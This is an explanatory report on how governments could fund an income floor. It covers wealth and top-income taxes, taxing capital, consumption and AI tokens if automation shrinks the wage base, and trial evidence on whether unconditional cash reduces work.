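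Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports widely differing forecasts for California's proposed billionaire tax. The union behind it projected about $100 billion in revenue, as did a paper by one of its drafters. The state's Legislative Analyst expected "tens of billions of dollars", with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax. A Hoover Institution paper estimated $30 billion, partly because the owners of nearly 30% of the taxable wealth had already left the state. It concluded that California would lose $38.9 billion overall after accounting for the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay.

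That conclusion implies a loss of about $69 billion in future income tax. The drafters' paper estimates that the state's billionaires together pay about $3.2 billion a year in income tax, so all of them would have to stay away for more than 21 years for the state to lose that much. Either billionaires pay much more income tax than the drafters think, or Hoover's estimate of the damage is far too high. The Legislative Analyst's figure is closer to the drafters' view of the yearly loss than to Hoover's, although it also casts doubt on the drafters' $100 billion figure.

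The Google co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin started moving out before the January cut-off, and Brin gave more than $100 million to the campaign against the measure. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg agreed to stay for eight years in exchange for non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax while keeping control. This deal answers a common objection to wealth taxes, that founders would have to give up their companies to pay them, but the owner of a private firm would find it harder to raise cash this way.

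California voters rejected Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, by 52.9% to 47.1% as of the 9 November count. Opponents spent more than ten times as much as supporters, and the union plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The union may have to change the state constitution first, because Proposition 42, which would ban new taxes on financial assets, was leading in the same count. The California Budget & Policy Center thought that if the billionaire tax passed, its backdated residency rule would likely face a legal challenge.

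Even the drafters' $100 billion would have paid for less than seven weeks of a national poverty-level floor, and only once. A yearly tax would instead keep taking a share of the return on wealth. If a fortune grows by 6% a year, a 5% wealth tax like that of Sanders and Khanna takes 83% of the growth, on top of other taxes, and Santens's top rate of 3% takes half. The people who pay would have a strong and lasting reason to move their wealth or understate it, and the tax office would struggle to stop them because it would have to value private companies and art every year. This makes the revenue from a national wealth tax much harder to predict than the revenue from a higher top rate on wages.

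### Could the top pay for a floor alone?

Michel (2026), in *Taxing the Rich Can't Close the Federal Deficit*, calculates that even a 100% tax on income above $1 million would not cover the federal deficit over ten years. Michel, who writes for the Cato Institute, concedes that such a rate is unrealistic, and nobody would report income that would be entirely taxed away. Covering the deficit is also harder than funding a floor, since the 2026 deficit was $1.99 trillion, more than twice the floor's net cost. With a = 1.5, people had about $1.7 trillion of income above $1 million in 2023. If governments already take 40% of that, around $1 trillion is left, which would cover the floor on paper but not the deficit. In practice, people would stop earning or reporting most of it.

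Supporters of higher taxes answer that Congress has barely tried to raise more from high incomes. In *Reaganism Broke US Tax Brackets. It's Time To Fix Them*, Gupta (2026) proposes doubling the number of federal brackets from seven to 14 and points out that the country once had dozens. More brackets would let Congress tax someone making $20 million at a higher rate than someone making $700,000. But each higher bracket would contain less income, so the change would affect who pays within the top 1% more than it would affect total revenue.

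Taxpayers between the median and the top 1% reported about $10.2 trillion of income in 2023, much more than the top 1% did. If the top 1% paid ten more percentage points and e were 0.25, $639 billion of the floor's net cost would remain. Covering that from this middle group would take 6.3% of their income on average, or $6,300 a year from someone on $100,000. If the top 1% faced a combined rate of 73%, the middle group would still have to pay 4.8%. The real share would be higher, because some of these households, such as a couple with two children on $80,000, would be net recipients of the floor.

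Cutting Canada's lowest income tax rate from 15% to 14% costs C$28.24 billion over five years, according to Davies. That is about C$5.6 billion a year, more than four times what the 37% bracket above C$1 million would raise. A government that needs a lot of money therefore gets far more from a small tax increase for everyone than from a large one on the highest incomes.

The bottom half of American taxpayers can contribute little. They paid $70 billion of federal income tax in 2023, and Jeff Bezos thinks they should pay none, Axios reports. Exempting them would use up almost half of the $145 billion from a ten-point tax increase on the top 1%, leaving about $75 billion for the floor.

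High earners could therefore pay for a large part of a floor but probably not for all of a poverty-level one. A realistic plan would need either a broad tax on the middle, such as the 10% value-added tax that Santens wants for the larger version, or a wealth tax that worked better than California's billionaires expected. A smaller floor would need less from either tax. Any of these plans would also be a political break with the past. The floor would need a lasting revenue increase of 2.67% of GDP, but Dynan and colleagues find that federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP over the past six decades, through many changes in top rates. Job losses to machines could make it easier to collect high earners' share, since they would then receive more of the nation's income.

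## What happens to tax revenue if machines do most of the work?

If income shifts from workers to owners of capital, those owners can pay for more of an income floor, but only if the government taxes capital income. At present, governments rely mainly on taxing earnings. Suppose a country funds its budget by taking an average of 35% of everyone's pay. With a labour share of 60%, it collects 21% of national income. If the labour share falls to 30%, it collects 10.5%, and the economy would have to double in size to raise the same revenue, while more people would need the floor.

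The US federal government depends heavily on taxes on work. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report from the research organisation RAND, find that individual income taxes and payroll taxes made up 84% of federal revenue in 2024. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, subtract the part that comes from investors and business owners and estimate that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour. Price and Suresh expect the loss of well-paid office jobs to reduce revenue the most, because people in those jobs pay a large share of income tax.

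Taxes on capital limit the fall in revenue. If the same country also taxes capital income at 15%, its revenue drops from 27% of national income to 21%, instead of halving. If the economy grows by 35% over the same period, the government ends up with 5% more money than before, though in a much richer country. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, uses a similar comparison to examine how far the labour share must fall before revenue falls. It considers permanent displacement highly unlikely and advises governments not to redesign their taxes around it. That advice is reasonable for a modest shift, since with the rates in the example, growth of 8% would make up for a fall in the labour share from 60% to 50%.

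A larger or faster shift to machine work would be harder to absorb. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate an average rich country over ten years under six sets of assumptions. Total revenue is roughly flat in the best case and 15% lower in the worst. With modest spending on displaced workers included, the worst-case loss is 28%. They present these figures as illustrations, not predictions.

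### Why governments collect less from capital

Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government would collect about 15% of the new capital income that AI generates for the top fifth of American households. It collects 25.9% of that group's income overall. They build the 15% in four steps:

- Tax takes about 10% of the return on new investments that earn just enough to attract investors. The rate is about 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings.
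- Tax takes about 28% of the income from existing assets and of unusually high profits. The company pays 21%, and shareholders then lose about 9% of the rest. Their rate is low because they can put off selling, and their heirs may never pay tax on the gain.
- If half of the new income is of each kind, the average is 19%.
- Tax evasion reduces this to 15%.

The last two steps are rough assumptions. If most of the new income were unusually high profits, the rate before evasion would approach 28%, and the gap would disappear.

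The gap has a large effect on public debt. In the scenario where AI raises only the incomes of the top fifth, faster growth lowers federal debt after 30 years by 49% of GDP. In the scenario of permanent displacement, the growth gains are twice as large, but debt is lower by the same amount because all the extra income goes to capital. If the government taxed that income at 25.9%, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. The official projection is 175% of GDP, so debt would be 81% of GDP with that tax rate and 126% without it.

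Even when everyone gains equally, higher revenue accounts for only 2 points of the 39-point fall in debt as a share of GDP. Spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30. For example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, not with national income. An income floor that kept pace with national income would lose that kind of saving.

Bastani and colleagues find a similar pattern in the European Union. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, yet government deficits grow by nearly 1% of total output, almost entirely because income moves from wages to capital. Deficits grow over three times as much in Slovakia and Greece, which tax labour much more heavily than capital, as in Luxembourg or the Netherlands, where the two rates are closer. Governments could avoid the larger deficits by letting cash benefits rise only with prices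 or wages, but people who rely on benefits would then fall further behind everyone else.

### The most that a tax on wages can raise

Could a government simply tax the remaining wages more heavily? In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood calculate the limit. Let α be the capital share of income, so that the labour share is 1 − α. Let ε be the percentage by which people work less when the part of each dollar they keep falls by 1%. A tax at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of national income. People then work less, which lowers output in proportion to (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)). The rate that raises the most money is

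τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)),

and it brings in (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)) of national income. The table uses ε = 0.5 for illustration.

| Labour share | Revenue from a 35% tax on wages | Rate that raises the most | Most that a tax on wages can raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% of national income | 77% | 46% of national income |
| 30% | 10.5% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 0.35% | 99.5% | 1% |

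The wage tax rate that raises the most revenue increases as machines take over, because output depends less on how much people work. But as a share of output, wage tax revenue can never exceed the labour share, so it falls towards zero as the capital share approaches 100%. No government would take 87% of people's pay, so in practice revenue would run short much sooner. Wages could still grow in dollars if the economy expanded fast enough, as Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge. Wage taxes might then fund an income floor with a fixed dollar cost for a while.

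### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes as long as people remain the main consumers of what machines produce. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing capital. If the consumption tax rate is τ_C, the equivalent rate on both is τ_C/(1 + τ_C), so a 25% tax on purchases matches a 20% tax on wages and existing capital.

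If a 25% consumption tax is added to every price, a worker who earns $50,000 can buy goods worth $40,000, the same as after a 20% wage tax. Someone who owns $1 million can buy goods worth $800,000, the same as after a one-time 20% tax on the fortune. If the owner waits a year and earns 5%, the $1.05 million buys goods worth $840,000, which is still 5% more, so the consumption tax does not reduce the return on saving. A 20% tax on investment income would cut that return from 5% to 4%. Korinek and Lockwood do not suggest taking a fifth of fortunes directly, since owners would see it as confiscation and might expect the government to do it again.

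Americans spend about two-thirds of national income, so a consumption tax of about 4% on everything they buy could fund a floor with a net cost of 2.67% of GDP. The rate would need to be higher in practice because governments exempt some goods and some sellers evade the tax. Recipients would also pay the tax, so a $16,000 payment would buy about 4% less unless the government increased the payment. Retired people who saved out of taxed wages would pay tax again when they spent their savings.

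Displaced people would buy less, so revenue from a tax on spending would fall, but by less than revenue from a tax on wages. Suppose that workers spend 90% of their income and owners of capital spend 40%. With a labour share of 60%, together they spend 70% of national income. With a labour share of 30%, they spend 55%. Taxable spending falls by about a fifth, while total wages fall by half. An income floor would recover part of the lost spending. If it moved 10% of national income from owners to people without work, who also spent 90% of it, total spending would rise from 55% to 60%.

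A billionaire who reinvests nearly everything pays little consumption tax for decades. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect a consumption tax to reduce inequality less than a tax aimed at capital. In the extreme case that Korinek and Lockwood consider, AI systems own nearly all the capital and use what they produce to build more machines. A tax on human consumption would then raise almost nothing, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount future benefits, about 4% a year. A higher tax rate would give people more now but leave less capital to produce income for them later.

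### Taxing profits without stopping investment

Economists divide profit into the normal return and rent. The normal return is what investors need to put up the money, including compensation for risk, and rent is anything above that. A tax on the normal return discourages some investment, while a tax on rent still leaves investors with the return they need.

Suppose that investors will build a data centre for $100 million if it earns at least $8 million a year. One site would earn $20 million a year and another $9 million. A 50% tax on all profit would leave the better site with $10 million and the other with $4.5 million, so investors would build only the better one and the government would collect $10 million. An 80% tax on rent, meaning profit above the required $8 million, would take $9.6 million from the better site and $0.8 million from the other. Both would still earn more than $8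 million after tax, so investors would build both and the government would collect $10.4 million.

But tax officials cannot see the $8 million. If nine AI start-ups fail and the tenth makes a fortune, part of that fortune pays investors for the risk of backing the other nine. A government could in theory tax only rent by letting companies deduct the whole cost of an investment at once, disallowing interest deductions, and refunding tax on losses as readily as it taxes gains, but few finance ministries would want to pay refunds to failing companies. Land and radio spectrum are easier cases because nobody has to be paid to create them. However, Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, so a tax on them could fund only part of a budget.

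The corporate tax already leaves out much of the normal return, since companies deduct interest and the wear on their equipment. A higher rate would therefore fall mostly on profits above that return. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate rates would have to roughly double for the government to collect as much from AI profits as from the wages they replaced. Raising the rate works only if there are profits to tax. If competition forces companies to sell AI at cost, customers get the gains through lower prices, and tax receipts could fall too. An income floor tied to prices would also cost less, but the interest on existing public debt would not shrink.

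### Tying the payment to capital income

Korinek and Lockwood would tax the normal return on capital only if a government could not raise enough from taxing consumption, for example because too many sellers evaded the tax. Growiec and colleagues are more favourable to taxing capital, since in their model its owners receive nearly all income once AI can do all essential work. A capital tax combined with a UBI would then narrow income gaps more than any other tax they study. Universal basic capital would have a similar effect by spreading ownership. But Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how much a heavy tax would reduce saving and investment, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main concern, so their result is about how income would be divided more than how much there would be.

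The payment also has to grow. A sum that stays the same in dollars soon matters little in a growing economy. If it follows prices, it buys the same goods each year, but recipients fall behind everyone else. Suppose total income grows by 35% and all the extra goes to capital, as in the scenario of permanent displacement. With a starting labour share of 60%, capital income grows from 40 to 75 for every 100 of original income, or by 87.5%. If prices and the population stay the same, a payment of $16,000 would become:

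| The payment follows | New payment |
|---|---|
| Prices | $16,000 |
| Total wages | $16,000 |
| National income | $21,600 |
| Capital income | $30,000 |

Growiec and colleagues recommend the last option. The payment and capital income would then grow together, so the government could fund the payment with the same tax rate on capital income every year. The legislature would not have to approve each increase.

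The same rule would cut payments when profits fell, possibly in a recession when people had just lost their jobs. A government could prevent this by guaranteeing that the payment never fell after adjusting for inflation, and by saving in good years to fund the guarantee. Growiec and colleagues also expect capital owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their profits. Writing the rule into law would make that harder, but a later government could change the law.

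### Would capital move abroad?

Dynan and colleagues warn that if one country raises its tax on capital, some investment will go elsewhere. The government would collect less than it expected, and the economy would grow more slowly. The severity of these effects depends on whether the country taxes capital based on where its owner lives or where the capital is located.

A company can build its next data centre in a country with lower taxes, so taxing data centres may drive them away. A tax on the owners is harder to avoid because they owe it wherever they invest. An American with shares in a Norwegian data centre, for example, still owes American tax on the dividends. Owners can avoid the tax only by hiding their wealth or moving, and Americans who move still owe federal tax unless they give up their citizenship.

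In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026), a researcher at University College London, assumes, based on studies of past wealth taxes, that each percentage point of tax eventually moves about 2% of household shareholdings offshore. A 3% wealth tax would therefore move about 6% offshore, and owners would hide or reclassify about another 2%. Losses of this size would be tolerable. But the largest owners of AI companies are few and have far more to gain from moving than the people in those studies, so the estimate may be too low for the fortunes that matter most.

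Governments could tax land, which owners cannot move abroad. Another option is to charge companies before they build the machines. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for countries to cap the number of robots and AI chips, sell permits to make them, and share the proceeds equally among citizens. The permits would work like a tax on capital paid in advance, which is harder to evade. The plan would need an agreement among all the countries that could make the machines.

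### Would taxes on AI services last?

Some politicians would rather tax AI itself. *34 Ways to Tax AI*, an October 2026 paper by Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, sets out options ranging from fees on data centres' water use to a windfall profits tax and a robot tax on employers. Most of the recent proposals, including Casar's bill, would tax tokens.

A fixed tax per token would quickly become too large relative to the price. Wossnig reports the writer Dave Friedman's objection that prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to a price of $10, but if the price fell to 5 cents, the tax would be 20 times the price. Providers also decide how their software divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the number without changing the service. A tax set as a percentage of the bill avoids both problems. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*,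 propose this form, with cloud computing companies checking the token counts. It would still miss anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines, because there is no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would tax only final customers. If a carmaker paid tax on the AI that designs its cars, it would pass that tax on to buyers in the price, and products that needed many rounds of AI work would carry the most tax. But exempting businesses would exempt most of the AI that replaces workers. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI services would pay no token tax, while a student using a chatbot would. A general value-added tax handles this better because it taxes what final customers buy from the bank or carmaker, however it was made.

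Korinek and Lockwood also oppose taxing computing power and robots for now, because such taxes would discourage investment. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, although the company had no say in the analysis. Their reasoning does not depend on that connection, since it follows a long-established principle of tax economics that governments should avoid taxing the tools of production.

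Growiec and colleagues expect revenue from any tax on AI services to shrink as AI becomes plentiful, because in their model the share of national income paid for AI software falls towards zero. In the short run, such a tax could reduce inequality even more than a general capital tax, because so few people own AI companies.

Wossnig expects the opposite. If businesses cannot do without AI and a few companies control it, those companies can keep raising their margins, and payments for AI could reach a quarter of output or more. The steep fall in token prices is some evidence for Growiec and colleagues' view, though total spending can still rise as the price per token falls. If a government funded its income floor with a token tax, the floor would depend on AI companies keeping their market power despite falling prices. Using such a tax for temporary help would be safer.

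### What can countries without large AI firms tax?

Most countries will buy AI from American or Chinese companies. Suppose a European firm employs ten clerks at a total cost of €400,000. In rich countries, taxes typically make up about a third of the cost of employing someone, so the government collects about €133,000. The firm then replaces the clerks with a foreign AI service that costs €200,000. That money leaves the country. The firm's profit rises by the €200,000 it saves, on which a 25% corporate tax yields €50,000. Until the clerks find new work, the government is €83,000 worse off, not counting any support it pays them.

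A foreign company may owe no tax on its local sales. Irwin and colleagues explain that multinational companies often assign their software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and record their profits there. In the main model used by Bastani and colleagues, automation improves public finances in the European Union if public services do not grow. When the capital is foreign-owned, they find that automation worsens public finances even without growth in services.

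A government in this position can still tax several things:

| Tax | What it can raise money from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value-added tax | Everything residents buy, including foreign AI subscriptions | Income that foreign owners spend elsewhere |
| Digital services tax, a percentage of a company's sales to local customers | Foreign AI companies' local revenue, wherever they record their profits | Firms that run downloaded models themselves |
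| Withholding tax on licence fees | Payments as they leave the country | Payments that companies route through other countries or relabel |
| Corporate tax | Local firms' savings from using AI | Profits recorded abroad |
| Wealth or capital income tax on residents | Their shares, including shares in foreign AI companies | Everything that foreigners own |
| Land tax | Sites and buildings, whoever owns them | Software |

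Wossnig simulates an AI-importing country modelled on the United Kingdom and finds that corporate, robot and token taxes mostly fail to capture the foreign owners' rent. Only a levy on sales or on cross-border payments captures it. Irwin and colleagues, by contrast, claim that importing countries would gain from token taxes. The disagreement may come from where governments collect the tax. Irwin and colleagues propose charging customers in the country where they use the AI, so their tax would work much like a digital services tax.

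The levy's rate would have to be high to fund a floor. In the example, a 3% levy on the subscription would raise €6,000, and closing the €83,000 gap would take about 42%. In Wossnig's simulation, the foreign rent is about an eighth of output, so a levy on it would have to be about 21% to raise 2.67% of GDP, the net cost of the American floor. The AI company might also add the levy to its prices, in which case local customers would pay for their own floor. Irwin and colleagues say economists still need to estimate how much of the cost companies would pass on.

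The idea of taxing AI tokens has spread beyond the United States. McElroy (2026) reports in *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* that a British think tank has raised a token tax as a possible source of revenue. Countries that host AI companies may resist letting customers' governments tax those companies. Irwin and colleagues consider a veto by the leading AI powers a serious obstacle.

An international agreement would work better than separate levies. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests building on the plan for a global minimum corporate tax agreed through the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and charging the most profitable digital companies a higher rate. A common minimum rate would give companies less reason to record profits in tax havens. It would help importing countries only if the agreement gave them a share of the revenue,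 which the governments of the countries with the AI companies would have to give up.

Without such an agreement, a country that imports its AI would do best to rely on its value-added tax, which most rich countries outside the United States already have. It could add land taxes and a levy on foreign digital sales. It could also buy shares in the foreign companies, through a public fund or through accounts for its citizens, to receive some of the profits as dividends. Buying shares would require money up front, and they may already be expensive by the time the need for an income floor is clear.

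## Do people work less when they receive unconditional cash?

The estimate that a poverty-level floor would cost a net $784 billion a year leaves out any fall in work that the payments might cause. Researchers have studied this effect since 1968, mostly by paying cash to randomly chosen people and measuring whether they work less than similar people who receive little or nothing.

### Two reasons to work less

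Suppose a shop assistant earns $20,000 a year by working 2,000 hours at $10 an hour. An income floor pays them $12,000 and takes back 40% of their earnings, so their income rises to $24,000 if they keep the same hours. They now need the last few hours' pay less, so they may choose to work fewer hours. Economists call this the income effect.

The take-back also cuts take-home pay from $10 to $6 an hour, so an afternoon off costs $24 in lost pay instead of $40. The substitution effect is the tendency to work less because each hour pays less. The assistant could cut their hours by a third, to 1,333 a year, and still have $20,000, as before.

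Someone who works the same hours at $15 earns $30,000, the break-even point, so the floor makes them no richer or poorer and only the substitution effect remains. For someone on $30 an hour, the two effects work in opposite directions. Losing $12,000 a year gives them a reason to work more, but keeping only $18 of each hour's pay gives them a reason to work less.

Cash can also help some people into work, for instance by paying for child care or a car repair. Theory therefore cannot predict the total effect, and a trial's design limits which part of it researchers can measure. A payment that never shrinks has only an income effect, while one that shrinks as earnings rise also has a substitution effect.

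### Payments that shrink as earnings rise

The US government ran four negative income tax experiments between 1968 and 1982. Researchers enrolled about 8,700 families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. They compared families who received a negative income tax, usually for three years, with families who could claim only existing benefits. According to *The negative income tax* (Moffitt, 1981), the average plan guaranteed an income of about the poverty line and took back 50 cents of each dollar earned. The poverty-level floor that Rossbach and Widerquist costed has almost the same terms, so these experiments are more relevant to it than most newer ones.

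Burtless, in *The Work Response*, averages the four sets of results, giving more weight to the larger samples:

| Group | Change in hours worked per year | Change in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands | −119 (−7%) | −4% |
| Wives | −93 (−17%) | −16% |
| Single mothers | −133 (−17%) | −15% |

The percentages for wives are large partly because wives worked few hours to begin with. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites official estimates that husbands worked about 2 fewer hours a week, wives 2.5 fewer and single mothers 2.8 fewer. Among men, most of the reduction came from a small number who spent longer between jobs. Moffitt notes that most men did not change their work, and suggests that few could choose their hours.

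Families had different plans, so analysts could separate the effects of the guarantee and the take-back rate. Moffitt reports that an extra $20 a week in the guarantee, in 1977 dollars, reduced work by 0.4 hours a week for husbands, 0.8 for wives and 1.8 for single mothers. A 10% increase in the take-back rate reduced work by 0.3 hours a week for husbands and 1.2 for wives, but increased it by half an hour for single mothers, apparently to make up for the lost income. In these experiments, the size of the guarantee generally mattered somewhat more than the take-back rate.

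The lost earnings made the payments much less effective at raising incomes. In Seattle and Denver, two-parent families received $2,700 a year more in benefits than the comparison families but earned about $1,800 less, so their total income was only about $900 higher.

Part of the reported loss was underreporting, because families received larger payments if they reported lower earnings. In the records that employers file for unemployment insurance, the drop in single mothers' hours in Gary was about 9% instead of 28%, and the drop in wives' earnings in Seattle and Denver almost disappeared. Burtless points out that hidden earnings cost taxpayers just as much as lost ones. A floor with a take-back would give people the same reason to underreport their income.

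The short duration of the payments distorted the results in the other direction. A worker who will need a wage again in three years has a reason to keep their job. But a temporary payment can also encourage people to take time off before it ends, which Burtless compares to a sale on leisure. In Seattle and Denver, about 30% of the families expected payments for longer than three years, mostly for five. Husbands with five-year payments cut their hours by up to 13% and wives by up to 27%, roughly twice as much as those with three-year payments did in their second year. On this evidence, a permanent floor at the poverty line would reduce real work by more than a three-year trial of the same payment does.

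Some effects lasted much longer than the payments. In *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, the economists Price and Song matched the Seattle and Denver participants to social security records. Adults who had received the payments later earned $1,800 a year less than the comparison group and were 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits. A Stanford thesis on the same research, *Essays on the economics of inequality*, finds that most of the lost earnings fell between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests that recipients retired earlier.

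If net recipients of the American floor earned 5% to 15% less, about the range in the table, the floor's net cost would rise by $50 billion to $150 billion a year, or 6% to 19%.

### Finland let unemployed people keep the payment

The Finnish trial of 2017 and 2018 mainly tested a stronger financial incentive to work. It replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 people with €560 a month. The payment left them no better off while they were out of work, but they kept all of it if they found a job, whereas other unemployed people lost benefits as their earnings rose.

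Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate how much Finland's basic income trial improved the reward for work. An unemployed person who took a job paying €2,000 a month would normally lose 65.5% of the pay to tax and reduced benefits, keeping about €690. Under the trial, they would lose 42.5% and keep about €1,150. The trial also freed participants from any duty to look for work. Officials chose the participants at random and nobody could refuse, so the results are not limited to people who volunteer for trials.

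In the first year, participants worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. In the second year, participants worked 6.6 days more than the comparison group, but in January 2018 the government tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits, which affected the two groups differently. The researchers cannot tell how much of the gain came from that reform.

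Better pay for work therefore had little effect on people who were already unemployed. A third of this population had only a basic education, and long spells without work were common. Kari Hämäläinen concluded in the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) that for some of them the obstacle to work was neither bureaucracy nor financial incentives. Participants did not become passive once the state stopped requiring them to look for work, and most kept using the employment services. Verho and colleagues think they did so mainly because people on training programmes received extra money.

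The trial cannot show whether people with jobs would cut their hours. The government had hoped to include them, but the tax authority could not make the necessary changes in time.

### Cash with no take-back

Between November 2020 and October 2023, two American charities paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois for an OpenResearch study that Sam Altman helped to fund. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined, and their average household income was $29,900, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40%.

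In its January 2026 revision, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less, from an average of 30. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,800 a year, or 5.4%, lower. Their partners reduced their hours about as much as recipients did, so for every extra dollar the household received, its income from other sources was about 28 cents lower.

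The estimated 4.1-point fall in employment combines surveys, which show a fall of 2.3 points, with employers' records, which show 6.6. The records leave out some freelance and gig work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into such jobs. Employment therefore fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

The charities' payments were tax-free and the recipients paid little tax on their wages, so when they earned less, the state lost only about 4 cents in revenue for each dollar paid. The state would lose much more under a floor with a 50% take-back. If households still earned 28 cents less for each dollar, it would lose 14 cents of surtax, and the substitution effect would probably reduce earnings further.

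#### A smaller German trial

The German association Mein Grundeinkommen paid people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. Researchers selected participants from more than two million applicants, choosing people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on middling incomes, almost all of whom had work. They compared 107 recipients with 1,580 others. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found practically no difference in employment between the two groups. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025), another account of the trial, concluded that recipients did not withdraw from the labour market.

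This result is easier to reconcile with the American one than it seems. German recipients also worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, the same reduction as in the OpenResearch study, but with only 107 recipients, this could be due to chance. The margin of error for employment runs from a fall of roughly 5 percentage points to a rise of 5, which includes the American fall of 4.1 points. Some recipients seem to have moved from full-time to part-time work. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the government lost about €90 a month in tax and social insurance for each recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, though the small sample makes this figure uncertain too.

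The German recipients' weekly working hours rose by 1.4 during the trial, but the comparison group's rose by 2.8. Without a comparison group, the trial would have seemed to show that a basic income makes people work more.

### What dozens of small pilots add

American cities and charities ran at least 122 guaranteed income pilots between 2017 and 2025 and paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) found 30 that chose recipients at random and published results on employment. Across these 30 pilots, the share of recipients with a job rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But in the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, which include the OpenResearch study, it fell by an average of 3.2 points.

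The larger pilots deserve more trust. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. With 150 people in each group and about half of them in work, chance can produce a difference of up to 11 percentage points in either direction. The published effects on employment range from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20. On average, 37% of participants also stopped answering surveys, and in the Los Angeles pilot, which had 3,202 recipients, 55% did. If people who had lost their jobs were less likely to reply in one group than in the other, the results would be wrong.

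Corinth and Mayhew advise caution in using any of the pilots to predict how a guaranteed income would affect employment. Campaigners for guaranteed income are more confident. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (September 2026), a review of more than 40 pilots, concludes that cash strengthens employment and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes. The review combines randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Many of the pilots started during the recovery from the pandemic, when low-income people generally were finding work, so a rise among recipients is evidence that cash increased employment only if the comparison group's rise was smaller.

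### Dividends, transfers and lottery prizes

Some payments reach whole populations or last indefinitely, which no pilot can do. Researchers studying these payments have to choose their own comparison groups, and their conclusions depend heavily on that choice.

Alaska's annual dividend is the longest-running example. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it had no effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Feinberg and Kuehn, whom Corinth and Mayhew also cite, found that 10% more income reduced work by up to 1.5% for men and 1.8% for married women. Neither result is surprising for a payment of about $1,600 a year, which is too little to live on. Payments from casino profits to members of the Eastern Cherokee tribe also had no measurable effect on parents' employment.

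Iran's transfers were much larger relative to local incomes. Economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei estimated that the payments initially equaled 28% of median household income per person. They found no general fall in work, except possibly among people in their twenties. Because the payments replaced subsidies, prices rose and households gained less than the full payment.

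Lottery winners cut back on work much more than people in cash pilots. In a 2024 study by Golosov and co-authors, American winners earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. Winners usually earn more than people in the pilots, and better-off people seem to respond more strongly. In a study by Vivalt and colleagues, recipients above the poverty line also reduced their earnings more than those below it. But a tax-funded floor would make high earners poorer. If losing money has the opposite effect to winning it, they would have a reason to work more, which would offset part of the substitution effect of a higher tax rate.

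The temporary child tax credit of 2021 provides a cleaner comparison for low-income families. The US government paid parents $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older child. Lippold and Łuczywek compared the two groups of parents using tax records. They found that 10% more income reduced employment by 3.4% among parents of young children, and by 5% among those on low incomes. These effects are larger than those in the big cash pilots, though the pandemic may have made people more willing than usual to stay at home.

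### Why do the results differ?

| Study | Payment and length | Take-back on the payment | Who received it | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax | About the poverty line, mostly 3 years | About 50% | Mostly low-income families | Hours down 7% for husbands, 17% for wives and single mothers |
| Finland | €560 a month for 2 years, replacing benefits | None | Unemployed people | 1.5 more days of work in the first year, possibly chance |
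| OpenResearch | $1,000 a month for 3 years | None | Low-income adults aged 21 to 40 | Employment down 4.1 points, hours down 4% |
| Germany | €1,200 a month for 3 years | None | Single adults, nearly all in work | No change in employment, hours down 1.3 a week, possibly chance |
| Alaska | About $1,600 a year, permanent | None | All residents | Employment unchanged or slightly lower |
| Iran | About $40 a month from 2010 | None | Nearly everyone at first | No general fall |
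| US lottery winners | Large prizes | None | People who buy tickets | Earnings down 52 cents per dollar |

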